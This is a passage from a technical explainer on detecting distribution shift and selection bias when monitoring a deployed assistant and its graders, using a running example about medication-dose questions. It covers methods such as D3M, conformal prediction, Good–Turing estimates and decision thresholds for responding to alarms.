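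The second weak point is the choice of observations. Weather stations stay in place whatever the weather, so the weather has little influence on which measurements exist. One of the exceptions damaged ERA-40. Its assimilation system used infrared satellite data only where the sky seemed cloud-free, and data from a microwave instrument only where it did not seem to be raining. This is preferential sampling, because clouds and rain depend on humidity. The satellite data showed that the forecast was too dry in the clear areas, so the system added moisture there. But it also spread the correction to neighbouring areas that were already humid, which caused too much rain over tropical oceans.

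User flags on the assistant's conversations are normally selected in this way. Suppose the developer adds them to the filter and assumes the usual flagging rates, under which 16.9% of flags concern doses. In the earlier example, a newspaper story made users slightly more than twice as likely to flag dose conversations, which raised the dose share of flags to 29.4%. One such week of flags would raise the filter's estimate of the dose share of all conversations from 2% to about 3.2%, although the true share is still 2%. An audit with twice the usual number of dose conversations raised the estimate only to 2.17%. The flags have more influence because there are more of them, and because a small change in the true share should produce a large change in the dose share of flags.

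The check on the innovations would detect that something is wrong, since Z would be about 23. It could not identify the cause, because a sudden doubling of dose questions would produce the same value. Giving the forecast less weight would make the estimate worse, because the filter would follow the flags even more closely.

The weighting formula should still work for a random audit, because random selection satisfies its assumption about the observations. The check on the innovations should also work, as long as nobody discards the surprising audits beforehand.

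Data-withholding experiments may be easier for the developer than for climate researchers, because repeating a calculation on a few thousand labels takes seconds. They work well for changes the developer made, such as a larger audit or a new classifier queue, since leaving out the additional conversations restores the earlier conditions. They work less well for changes in users' habits. The developer can remove this week's flags to see how much they contributed to the estimate, but cannot find out which of this week's conversations last year's users would have flagged.

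## Estimating uncertainty and using it as a warning sign

The variance in a Kalman filter allows for chance errors in the audit and for slow drift in the dose share, but not for users who begin to flag different things. Most measures of uncertainty leave out the same possibility. An estimate about the assistant's conversations can be wrong for three reasons:

- Noise in the case: a user asks "Can I take two?" and closes the window. The question might concern tablets or library books, and no model could tell which from the text.
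- Ignorance of the model: the classifier has seen few questions about veterinary drugs, so a second classifier with the same training data might label them differently. More training data would help.
- Ignorance of the selection: nobody knows exactly what makes users flag a conversation, so nobody knows how far the flagged ones resemble the rest.

In the reference period, 100 of 590 flags concerned doses. The usual 95% interval for that share runs from 13.9% to 20.0%, but the true share among all conversations was 2%. The interval is correct for flags because it describes how much the share would vary if users kept flagging in the same way. If a classifier had labelled the flags, the developer could repeat the calculation with several classifiers and widen the interval to reflect uncertainty about the classifier, but it would still be centred near 17%. To account for uncertainty about how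 users choose what to flag, the developer has to assume a range for δ, as in the earlier sensitivity analysis.

### When equally good models disagree

Suppose two classifiers judge whether the assistant's dose answers are acceptable. Each is wrong about 5% of the reference answers, so they can disagree on at most 10% of them. This week they disagree on 20% of answers. Exactly one of them is wrong about each disputed answer, so at least one now has an error rate of 10% or more. The developer can work this out without labeling any of this week's answers, but can't tell which classifier got worse. Comparing the classifiers also doesn't reveal mistakes that both make.

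Detectron, a method that Tom Ginsberg and colleagues published in 2023, tests for such disagreement by training extra models to match the labels on old data while disagreeing with the deployed model on new data as often as possible. If they can disagree with it more often than they could on old inputs, the method raises an alarm. Each check requires the original training data and another round of training.

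Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a cheaper method called D3M, which replaces the training with random draws:

1. Train the deployed model so that its last layer gives a normal distribution of scores for each class instead of a single score. Its official prediction is the class with the highest average probability.
2. Take a small sample of held-out reference inputs. For each input, draw scores from the distribution, convert them to probabilities, and draw a class from those. Calculate how often the drawn class differs from the official prediction.
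3. Repeat the draws many times on the same inputs, and record the highest disagreement rate.
4. Do this for many reference samples. The recorded maxima show how much disagreement is normal.
5. In use, calculate the same maximum for an equally large sample of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it falls in the top 10% of the reference maxima, or whatever fraction α the developer has chosen.

The draw of scores represents uncertainty about the model, and the draw of a class represents noise in the individual case. Because D3M combines the two in one number, an alarm may mean that the new inputs are unfamiliar or only that more of them are ambiguous. The sampled models also differ only in their last layer, so they share any error the earlier layers make on a new kind of input. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the models vary too little as a result, and they add variety artificially with a setting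 that spreads out the probabilities before the class is drawn.

They tested D3M on three data sets where the model was known to do worse: heart disease records from different hospitals, a newer version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and tissue slides from different hospitals. The table gives the percentage of tests that raised an alarm, with α at 10%:

| Data | New cases | D3M | Detectron | Classifier trained to tell old from new |
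|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| Photographs | 10 | 40% | 37% | 3% |
| Photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 89% | 97% | 11% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 99% | 96% | 59% |

D3M comes close to Detectron in most of these tests without needing the training data, but its results on the heart records varied widely between training runs. With 50 cases, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs. With 20 cases, the average rate was only 25%, lower than with ten cases. A hospital that trains one model cannot know how well that particular run detects changes.

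In a further test, a model predicted which hospital patients would die within 14 days. It was trained on records from before 2018 and lost little accuracy in later half-years, and D3M raised few alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was clearly less accurate on patients of other ages. D3M detected this, but so did every other method, so its main advantage here was raising few alarms in the first case.

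### What the guarantees for D3M cover

The proofs cover an idealised two-class version that searches every model that fits the reference data about as well as the deployed one. If none of these models disagrees with the deployed one more on new inputs than on old ones, the chance of an alarm is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training cases. This bound holds for any number of new cases.

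The guarantee of detection is weaker. The required number of new cases is proportional to

1 / (ξ − 2ε)²

where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement that any well-fitting model shows, and ε is the deployed model's error rate on reference data. If ε is 5%, disagreement has to rise by more than ten points before the theorem guarantees anything. With a poor model, the alternatives may already disagree with it so much on the reference data that the maximum does not rise at all. D3M then raises an alarm about as rarely as if nothing had changed, even with unlimited new cases.

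A rise in disagreement also does not prove a rise in errors. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it would if disagreement rose by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event differs between old and new inputs. But disagreement between two fixed models is such an event, so its probability cannot rise by more than κ, and the condition cannot hold after a real shift. The evidence that disagreement indicates harm therefore comes from the experiments. Disagreement does establish that the old data no longer determine which prediction is right, but the deployed model may still be right.

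Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, extend the approach to tabular foundation models, which read a table of labelled examples and predict new rows without further training. Their method, CALD, briefly adjusts the model's output layer to change its predictions on new cases while keeping those on a labelled reference set correct. If the new cases resemble the reference cases, these aims conflict and the loss on the reference set stays high, so an unusually low loss triggers the alarm. On 14 data sets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts. Its detection theorem applies only to very severe shifts, and the theorem's condition held on none of the ten benchmarks where the researchers estimated it. The limit on false alarms does not cover their main comparison either, because they chose the learning rates using data they knew had shifted.

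Detectron and CALD use the same training loss to produce disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimising this kind of loss can fail to find the greatest possible disagreement, even with unlimited data, so a monitor that relies on it could miss some disagreement. In the paper's experiments on estimating a model's error, a corrected loss found more disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios. The corrected loss also made a test for harmful shift more powerful.

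None of this helps if outcomes change but inputs don't, as in the earlier example of the regulator who halves a maximum dose. D3M's maximum disagreement then has the same distribution as before, so with α at 10%, D3M raises an alarm in 10% of samples whether the assistant's answers are still correct or have all become dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that an input's correct label never changes.

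### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a classifier assigns each conversation to one of 30 topics, and reviewers have labelled 99 randomly chosen conversations. The developer scores each of these as one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct topic. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that is 0.85, the set for a new conversation contains every topic with a probability of at least 15%.

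This works because the new conversation's score, ranked with the 99 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. A bad classifier makes the sets less useful, but they still have the promised coverage. The calculation only requires the old and new conversations to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. If reviewers had labelled 99 flagged conversations instead, the 90% would apply to future flagged conversations.

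A change in the typical size of the prediction sets is a warning sign that can be measured without labels. But if the classifier becomes confidently wrong, the sizes stay the same, and detecting the loss of coverage requires labels. The coverage guarantee is also an average over all conversations, so 90% coverage overall could mean zero coverage for conversations about doses and 91.8% for the rest.

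The weighted form, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019, corrects for covariate shift. Suppose the correct topic misses the threshold in 25% of conversations from the carers' app and 6.25% of the others. Coverage is 90% when carers make up their usual 20% of traffic, but drops to 86.25% if their share doubles to 40%. The developer can restore 90% coverage by giving each labelled conversation from the carers' app a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of 0.75, weighting the new conversation as well, and finding the 90% point of the weighted scores. This works only if the weights are right, the labelled conversations include examples of every kind that now occurs, and the relation between features and topics hasn't changed. The same method can correct for reviewers who read one app more than another, but not for flags that depend on unrecorded content.

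The adaptive form makes no assumption about how the data change. It starts with a target error rate α and adjusts the working rate α_t after each labelled case:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the correct topic and 0 otherwise, and γ is the size of the adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The working rate α_t can stay level only if one set in ten misses. It cannot drift far below zero, where every set contains all the topics, or far above one, where every set is empty. After 10,000 labelled cases, the average miss rate must therefore be within about one percentage point of 10%, however the data changed. The developer can treat a long fall in α_t as a warning that the classifier needs ever larger sets to reach the target.

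But a system could reach the target simply by listing all 30 topics nine times out of ten and none the tenth time.

The assistant's greater difficulty is getting labels. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that existing methods for arbitrarily changing data typically assume that the true label arrives at every step. Some newer methods need less feedback. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) applies the adaptive rule when a system learns only about the options it selected, and the rule still meets its target on average for any sequence of inputs. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) analyses labels that arrive with a fixed probability, as they would in a random audit. At 200 audited conversations a week, the ordinary rule would take 50 weeks to receive 10,000 labels, and an average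 over 50 weeks can hide a month with a very high miss rate. If the developer updated the rule using only flagged conversations, the rule would control the miss rate among those, but the rate among the others would remain unknown.

### Confidence when the questions change

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the common measure of calibration, expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Analysts estimate it by grouping answers with similar confidence.

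A model's calibration on familiar data may not carry over to new data. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains language models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, cites a 2019 study by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues for this point. Newer models and methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. After training on mathematics problems, CALIBER's method gave the most reliable probabilities of the methods compared on two other collections of questions, but the paper still reports that calibration outside the training distribution "remains challenging". *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models in some languages and tested them in others. Its method had a calibration error of 0.08, against 0.14 for the models' own token probabilities, although its formal guarantee does not hold when the language changes.

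The remaining errors tend toward overconfidence, which *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) identifies as the dominant failure. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, also found that current language models were overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

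This pattern makes average confidence a poor warning sign. Suppose the assistant is 90% confident on easy questions and right 95% of the time, and 80% confident on hard ones and right 65% of the time. With 20% hard questions, its average confidence is 88% and its accuracy is 89%, so it looks well calibrated. If the share of hard questions rises to half, confidence falls by three points and accuracy by nine. A developer who reads confidence as an estimate of accuracy will see only a third of the drop.

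### A certified threshold after outcomes change

Many systems use confidence to decide when to act. A selective predictor, for example, answers only when a reliability score exceeds a threshold and leaves the remaining cases to a person. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how many labelled cases it takes to certify such a threshold, for example by showing with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the answers above it are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, about 179 labelled answers give an 80% chance of success. Certifying 50 groups at once takes 450 answers in each group, or 13,407 in each if the true error rate is 9%. The assistant's random audit finds four dose conversations a week, so certifying dose answers alone would take at least 45 weeks.

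The certificate applies only to the distribution that supplied the labels. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when the distribution changes, using classifiers that sort requests to a virtual assistant by intent. When they raised the share of requests that fit none of the known intents to 30%, the proportion of correct answers above the old threshold fell to 75.3%, against a target of 90%. Reweighting with the true shares raised it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated shares, it answered 68.7% of requests, and 86.7% of those answers were correct.

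Then they left the inputs unchanged and turned some confident, correct outcomes into errors. Reweighting doesn't help here, because the old and new inputs have the same distribution. When the change affected 5% of these outcomes, a new threshold based on fresh labels let the system meet its target again but roughly halved the share of requests it answered. When the change affected 10%, no threshold passed.

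They also ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points, with a Bonferroni correction. Within 2,000 probes, it detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% change in outcomes. The paper does not define the 11.3%, but it is probably the share of runs in which the monitor raised an alarm, since five models with 30 repetitions each make 150 runs, and 17 alarms would give that figure.

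The paper is also unclear about whether a probe is a request or a label. If it is a request, the monitor had about 100 labels, and the change added two or three errors. With an ordinary error rate of 5%, chance often moves the count by that much. If a probe is a label, the monitor had 2,000 labels, and the change would have added up to 50 errors to the usual 100, which even a cautious test should detect in most runs. The low detection rate fits the first reading better.

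The sample-size formula given earlier gives about 540 labels to detect a rise from 5% to 7.5% with 80% power, even for a single test without correction. If 5% of requests are labelled, the system would handle nearly 11,000 requests while those labels were collected. If it answered them all, users would receive about 270 additional wrong answers before the test could be run.

### Topics that the sample has missed

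All these methods start from cases that somebody has seen. A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates how much is missing. If n observations include f₁ types that appeared exactly once, the probability that the next observation belongs to an unseen type is about

f₁ / n

Suppose 46 of the 200 audited conversations concern topics that came up only once. Then about 23% of all conversations, or some 11,500 a week, concern topics absent from the audit. This estimate comes from removing each audited conversation in turn and checking whether the other 199 include its topic. In 46 of the 200 cases they do not, which gives an estimate of how often a conversation brings up a new topic.

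The estimate is rough. If 20 further topics appeared exactly twice, a standard 95% interval runs from about 14% to 32%. The estimate also depends on how finely reviewers divide the topics. "Medication" will come up many times in 200 conversations, while "paracetamol for a toddler after a vaccination" may come up once. A developer using the figure as a warning sign has to keep the topic definitions fixed, and also the sample size, because a larger audit leaves fewer topics unseen.

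A topic that appeared once or twice is hardly better known than one that never appeared. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the idea to all types with fewer than τ observations:

B(τ) = the total probability of types that appeared fewer than τ times

When τ is 1, B is the quantity that Good and Turing estimated. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on well-observed types, with weight 1 − B, and accuracy on poorly observed types, with weight B. If B is 60%, and the assistant is right 97% of the time on well-observed topics and 80% on the others, its overall accuracy is 86.8%. Pal and colleagues suggest calculating B before relying on conformal prediction, because even when prediction sets have the guaranteed average coverage, their errors can still be concentrated in poorly observed types.

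They report that B(5) is 94.9% both for movement data from wearable sensors and for the diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions, and conclude that such blind spots are a general property of deployed systems. The matching figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. The sensor data contain 12 activities in 1,674 time windows, an average of 140 windows per activity, so hardly any activity would have fewer than five. B(5) reaches 94.9% for these data only when the activities are subdivided by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, and a coarser or finer division would give a different figure. For the hospital data, 94.9% means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that occurred fewer than five times.

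Pal and colleagues also calculated these results from the observed shares instead of the Good–Turing estimate. The observed shares give every unseen type a probability of zero, so B(1) is always zero, even when the audit suggests 23%. The difference is smaller at higher thresholds. Suppose 130 of the 200 audited conversations concern topics that appeared one to four times, and ten more concern topics that appeared five times. The observed shares give a B(5) of 65%, and the Good–Turing method gives 70%.

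Both estimates assume independent observations from one distribution, and they describe only the population that the selection process lets through. If a hospital's contract keeps its conversations private, its topics cannot appear even once, so they add nothing to the 23%. Selection can also lower the estimate misleadingly. If reviewers stop sampling at random and search for "mg", they will read about fewer topics, with fewer appearing only once. The estimated share of unseen topics might fall from 23% to 5%, even though the reviewers now know less about what users ask.

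## Finding the cause of an alarm and deciding what to do

Suppose an alarm goes off because doses make up 29.4% of the week's flags instead of the usual 16.9%. The cause may lie in the environment, the selection process or the measuring instrument, and the assistant's developer can look for it in six steps:

| Step | What a positive result implies |
|---|---|
| 1. Check the data pipeline and the grader for faults and recent updates | The number may be wrong, so repair the fault and recalculate |
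| 2. Check who could be observed, and whether that changed | The rise may come from the selection, so compare only cases that were observable in both periods |
| 3. Grade stored old cases again with the current instrument | If their grades differ from the original ones, the instrument has changed |
| 4. Run the old and new instruments side by side | The gap shows whether a correction is possible |
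| 5. Draw a fresh random audit | If the share still differs from the reference sample, the environment has probably changed |
| 6. Test whether performance has worsened | If it has, the shift is harmful |

The checks that take the least effort come first, and the later steps depend on them. For example, a random audit provides little evidence if the reviewers' grading guidelines changed last week. An alarm can also have several causes at once, so after fixing a fault, the developer should recalculate the number and see whether the alarm persists.

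### Faults in the data

Suppose the log gets the name of the app from a table of accounts, and records "general app" whenever the lookup fails. If the lookup fails for half of the carers' conversations, the log wrongly assigns 5,000 conversations to the general app, 300 of them about doses. The share of general-app conversations about doses then appears to rise from 1% to 1.6%, although users' behaviour hasn't changed. A count of failed lookups would reveal the fault.

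A real change in users can look the same in the data as a recording error. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will cancel. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It may also fall because a failed lookup fills the records with zeros, which don't help predict who will cancel.

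Leest and colleagues first tried two existing ways to estimate the model's performance without new labels. Importance weighting, the reweighting of old labelled cases described earlier, assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs new records with old labelled ones, on the assumption that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1:

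| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the records lost their activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption about the cause was right. When both causes were present, assuming no change was more accurate than using either method.

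Their own method reproduces both kinds of change on old data:

1. Use the pipeline's records, such as whether each lookup succeeded, to measure how often each fault occurs in the new data.
2. Introduce the same faults at the same rates into old, labelled data.
3. Weight the old cases to match the new population, using only values that the faults have not affected.
4. Run the model on these cases and compare its predictions with the known labels.

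Repeating the test without one of the faults estimates how much a repair would gain.

They tested this on twelve public data sets with differing populations and on three that cover cancellations, journey times and loan defaults over time. When data were missing, the combined method's estimates of accuracy for cancellations were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting, 6.3 for optimal transport and 13.5 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the best, but assuming no change did better for the F1 score on loans with missing data.

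In a simulated twelve-week case with five faults, the most obvious fault was not always the one most worth repairing. In week 6, user profile lookups failed for many subscribers, but correcting a wrong payment code would have helped far more than repairing the lookups. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled.

Leest and colleagues introduced all the faults themselves, and in the main experiments the method's input specified which ones were present. The results therefore show how well the method measures the effect of a known fault. The assistant's developer could apply the method to log fields such as app and language, but the experiments did not cover text.

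### Who could be observed

For the second step, the developer needs the dated list of filters. Software rules are easy to check because the developer can rerun them on past conversations. For example, if somebody lowered the threshold for the classifier queue on Tuesday, the developer can apply the new threshold to conversations from the reference period. If this enlarges the queue by as much as it grew after Tuesday, the new threshold explains the growth.

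Testing whether a new consent default caused the rise requires a different comparison, limited to accounts whose settings stayed the same. If the rise also appears among those accounts, the new default cannot be the whole explanation. But nobody can replay how users react to a newspaper story, so the cause of a jump in flags often remains unknown until the audit.

### Grading old cases again

Stored conversations don't change, so if their grades do, the grader has changed. Suppose reviewers once counted 28 dose conversations in a stored sample of 1,000, and under the current guidelines they count the same 28 and ten more. If the old and new standards were equally strict, all ten disagreements would go in the same direction only about once in 500 times. With two separate samples of 1,000, chance alone would produce a difference of ten or more about a fifth of the time.

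Many developers now use a language model as a judge, often one hosted by another company. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe such a system at a large US retailer, where a language model scores product recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours. They warn that the hosted model could change without notice, but they do not report having seen this happen. Their evidence comes from a test in which they gave the judge a new prompt with different scoring instructions.

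On about 420 recommendations that people had labelled, the new prompt reduced the share that the judge, OpenAI's o3, marked as bad from 24.1% to 20.3%. A dashboard would have shown an improvement even though the recommendations were the same. The judge also became less accurate, as the chance that it ranked a random bad recommendation below a random good one fell from 87% to 83%. The new prompt, which had been tuned for o3, lowered the same figure for GPT-5 from 84% to 53%, barely better than chance.

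MOSS's alarm for sudden changes compares each run with the previous seven days. It goes off if the average score falls by 1.5 points or if the share marked as bad rises by 15 percentage points. A fall of four points in that share would not trigger it. When the alarm goes off, it does not show whether the recommendations got worse or the judge got stricter, because both lower the same scores. Nesen and colleagues chose the thresholds by judgement and have not yet measured the alarm's false alarms or delay. They intend it to complement regular regrading of a fixed set.

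*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested that kind of regrading. People label a fixed set of cases, called anchors, before monitoring starts, and the current judge regrades one of them at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed. One betting monitor of the kind described earlier tracks this gap, and another tracks new cases. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or soon enough after the other one, the method attributes the alarm to the judge.

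Li replaced one Gemini model with another partway through a stream of 1,200 cases, which raised the average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five new cases, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 new cases, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each type of text.

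A stricter judge is harder to identify, because lower scores also look like a worse product. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method reached the correct verdict with the larger anchor set in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. In these runs, the anchor alarm could come up to 300 cases after the main one. In a similar test with the smaller anchor set, artificially lowered scores and a shorter window of 50 cases, the method wrongly attributed the fall to the product in 98 of 120 runs on chatbot answers.

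In half of these runs, the product had also become worse, but the method was designed to return only the verdict "judge". That verdict therefore does not rule out a worse product, and the developer still has to correct the grades and test again.

### Two graders side by side

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three judges on the same research proposals and found a different change in each. Qwen 3.6 gave scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still varied between proposals.

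They recommend a different response to each kind of change. If scores have moved but their order is mostly the same, the developer can convert old scores to the new scale. If the order has changed, no conversion can restore it, and the developer has to regrade the old cases or keep the old judge. A judge that gives almost everything the same score is unfit for use.

According to Zhang and Yang, about 200 gradings of well-chosen cases are enough to tell which response is needed. They fixed the thresholds for this test after seeing some of their data, then tried it on two later pairs of models. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the test indicated conversion. On a larger set of proposals, these two judges put 33% on opposite sides of the cutoff before conversion and 19% after, which is still too much disagreement for anyone who acts on individual grades.

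The results also depend on the kind of text being judged. The Mistral version that failed on proposals could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones. Similarly, a judge that passes a test on recipes may misgrade answers about doses, so the developer's anchors should include both.

A side-by-side test is possible only while the old version is still available. One model version became unavailable midway through *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading. The study found that an upgrade within one model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Regrading 20 essays caught four of the five shifts the study examined, so a small fixed set is much better than none.

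### A fresh audit, and a test for harm

Once the grader is sound, the developer can draw a new random audit. Reviewers can grade its 200 conversations mixed with 200 random ones from the reference period, without seeing the dates. If they have become stricter since last year, they will be equally strict with both groups, and knowing about the alarm cannot affect how they grade the new ones. A similar dose share in both groups would suggest that flagging has changed.

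If the dose share really has doubled, the developer still needs to know whether the answers have become worse. At an error rate of 5%, an increase from 1,000 to 2,000 dose conversations a week raises the number of wrong answers from about 50 to about 100, even though the assistant is as accurate as before. In that case, adding pharmacists might be the right response. If the error rate has risen, someone has to find out which answers are wrong and fix them.

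Some systems go directly from an alarm to retraining. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) monitors a toxic-comment classifier for changes in overall language and in specific risks, such as the share of comments that are toxic but missed. The risk monitors detected risks that the language monitor did not. An alarm triggers an update on selected examples, mostly ones the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about. In a test on a different collection of comments, this raised the share of toxic comments caught from 71% to 85%.

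Xin and colleagues had the correct labels in these experiments, but a live service may not have them when the alarm goes off. Retraining before checking the judge is also risky, because if a change in the judge caused the alarm, the classifier will learn the judge's new mistakes.

### How probable a real change is

Suppose one in five earlier jumps of this kind turned out to be a real doubling of the dose share, so the developer starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25. To keep the calculation simple, assume that the only alternative is an unchanged share of 2%. The next random audit contains eight dose conversations in 200, which has a likelihood ratio of 4.9, as calculated for the betting monitor. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are

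0.25 × 4.9 = 1.22

which is a probability of 55%. A second week with eight dose conversations raises the odds to 6.0 and the probability to 86%. If the second week instead contains the usual four, the probability falls to 26%.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If only one in 20 earlier jumps had been real, the first audit would raise the probability that this one is real to just 20%.

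### When acting costs less than waiting

Let p be the probability of a real change, a the cost of acting when nothing has changed, and b the extra cost of waiting when the change is real. The expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × a for acting and p × b for waiting. Acting is cheaper when

p > a / (a + b)

Suppose the developer could add a notice to every answer about doses for a week, asking users to check with a pharmacist. If nothing has changed, the notice causes 10 units of harm through annoyance and lost use. If the share has doubled, a week without the notice causes 30 units of additional harm. The developer should show the notice when the probability that the share has doubled is above 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. That means waiting at the initial 20% and showing the notice at 55%.

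Suppose permanently withdrawing dose answers does 300 units of harm if nothing has changed. If the doubling is real, withdrawal prevents 30 units of harm a week for ten weeks, or 300 in total. Because the two amounts are equal, the threshold for withdrawal is a 50% probability that the doubling is real, so a probability of 55% seems to justify it.

However, the formula compares withdrawing now only with never withdrawing. The developer could also wait for one more audit and withdraw if it contains six or more dose conversations:

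| Choice at 55% | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Withdraw now | 135 |
| Never withdraw | 165 |
| Wait a week, then decide | 73 |
| Show the notice for that week, then decide | 61 |

The 73 is the sum of 16.5 for harm during the week of waiting, 27.6 for the chance that the audit misses a real doubling, and 28.8 for the chance that it leads to a needless withdrawal. The last row assumes that the notice protects users as well as withdrawal would, but only for a short time, because people soon stop reading it.

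An irreversible response therefore needs stronger evidence than the simple threshold suggests, because acting at once gives up the chance to learn more. But immediate withdrawal would be better if the week of waiting could cause a loss of more than about 140 units, for instance because the errors might be lethal, and no notice could prevent them.

### If the audit was selective too

The likelihood ratio of 4.9 assumes a random audit. Suppose a storage fault had spared conversations about doses, because they tend to be longer, but deleted half of all the others before the audit sample was drawn. Dose conversations would then be twice as likely as others to enter it, so an unchanged share would appear as 3.9%, as in the earlier example, and a doubled share as 7.7%. The audit found eight in 200, or 4%, which is almost what the developer should expect if nothing has changed. The likelihood ratio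 falls from 4.9 to 0.1, and the probability of a doubling from 55% to 2.5%.

Often the developer will suspect such a fault without being sure of it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a fault began when the flags jumped, and that this chance is the same whether or not the dose share doubled. The probability of a doubling is then 36% after the first week with eight dose conversations, compared with 55% if the audit is known to be random. After the second week it is 46%, compared with 86%.

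More weeks of similar counts will leave the probability that the share doubled close to 50%. Either the share doubled and the audit was fair, or the share stayed the same and the audit was selective. These two explanations were equally probable at the start and would produce almost the same counts. The developer would learn more by comparing the number of stored conversations with the number in the log, which would reveal the deletions within minutes.

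### Current practice

Few of the steps above have an agreed standard. Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' views at three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Participants reported a lack of monitoring standards, trustworthy labels and performance baselines. One called recording measurement uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Without an estimate of that uncertainty, a team cannot calculate how strongly an audit's results indicate a real change.

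Another participant found it unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. Others asked who was responsible for fixing incidents and who had the power to act on a finding. These comments come from the organisers' notes, not a survey, so they do not show how many companies lack a plan.

One participant also asked how tying interventions more closely to the results of drift monitoring affects the monitoring itself. For example, the notice about doses might change how often users ask about doses or flag the answers, so the developer should judge the notice's effect from random audits and graded answers.

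In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also asked companies and the public how they monitor AI-enabled medical devices in use. The questions covered what triggers a closer evaluation, how respondents define a decline in performance, and what they do about it. The comment period ran until December 1, 2025. The FDA stated that the request was neither draft nor final guidance, so it did not require device makers to do anything.

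The request lists changes in patients, clinical practice, data inputs and hospital infrastructure as possible causes of a decline, and groups them under the term "data drift". These causes call for different remedies. A hospital whose patients have become older may need a retrained model, while one whose laboratory has started reporting results in new units needs to correct the conversion.

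## Detecting change in how language models are used

The developer of a language model can compare thousands of conversations from different weeks, but the model, while answering a user, often has only that user's conversation and whatever its tools return. Self-selection limits what can be learned in both cases, but in different ways.

### Which conversations the developer may read

Even very large logs are incomplete. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, employees' chats, the Enterprise version, the programming interface (API) and the coding tool Codex. For technical reasons, it also excluded conversations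 with attached files, so a patient's questions about the doses in an uploaded discharge letter would not appear.

Changes in consent can also create a false trend. Suppose users allow the assistant's developer to read 80% of conversations, whatever the topic. That is 40,000 a week, of which 800, or 2%, are about doses. After a news story about leaked medical data, users withdraw permission for half of the dose conversations and a tenth of the others. The developer can now read 35,680 conversations, of which 400, or 1.1%, are about doses. Even a random audit of these will suggest that dose questions have become much rarer. The fall in the number of readable conversations is a warning, and the earlier check on accounts whose settings stayed the same would show no change in the share of dose conversations.

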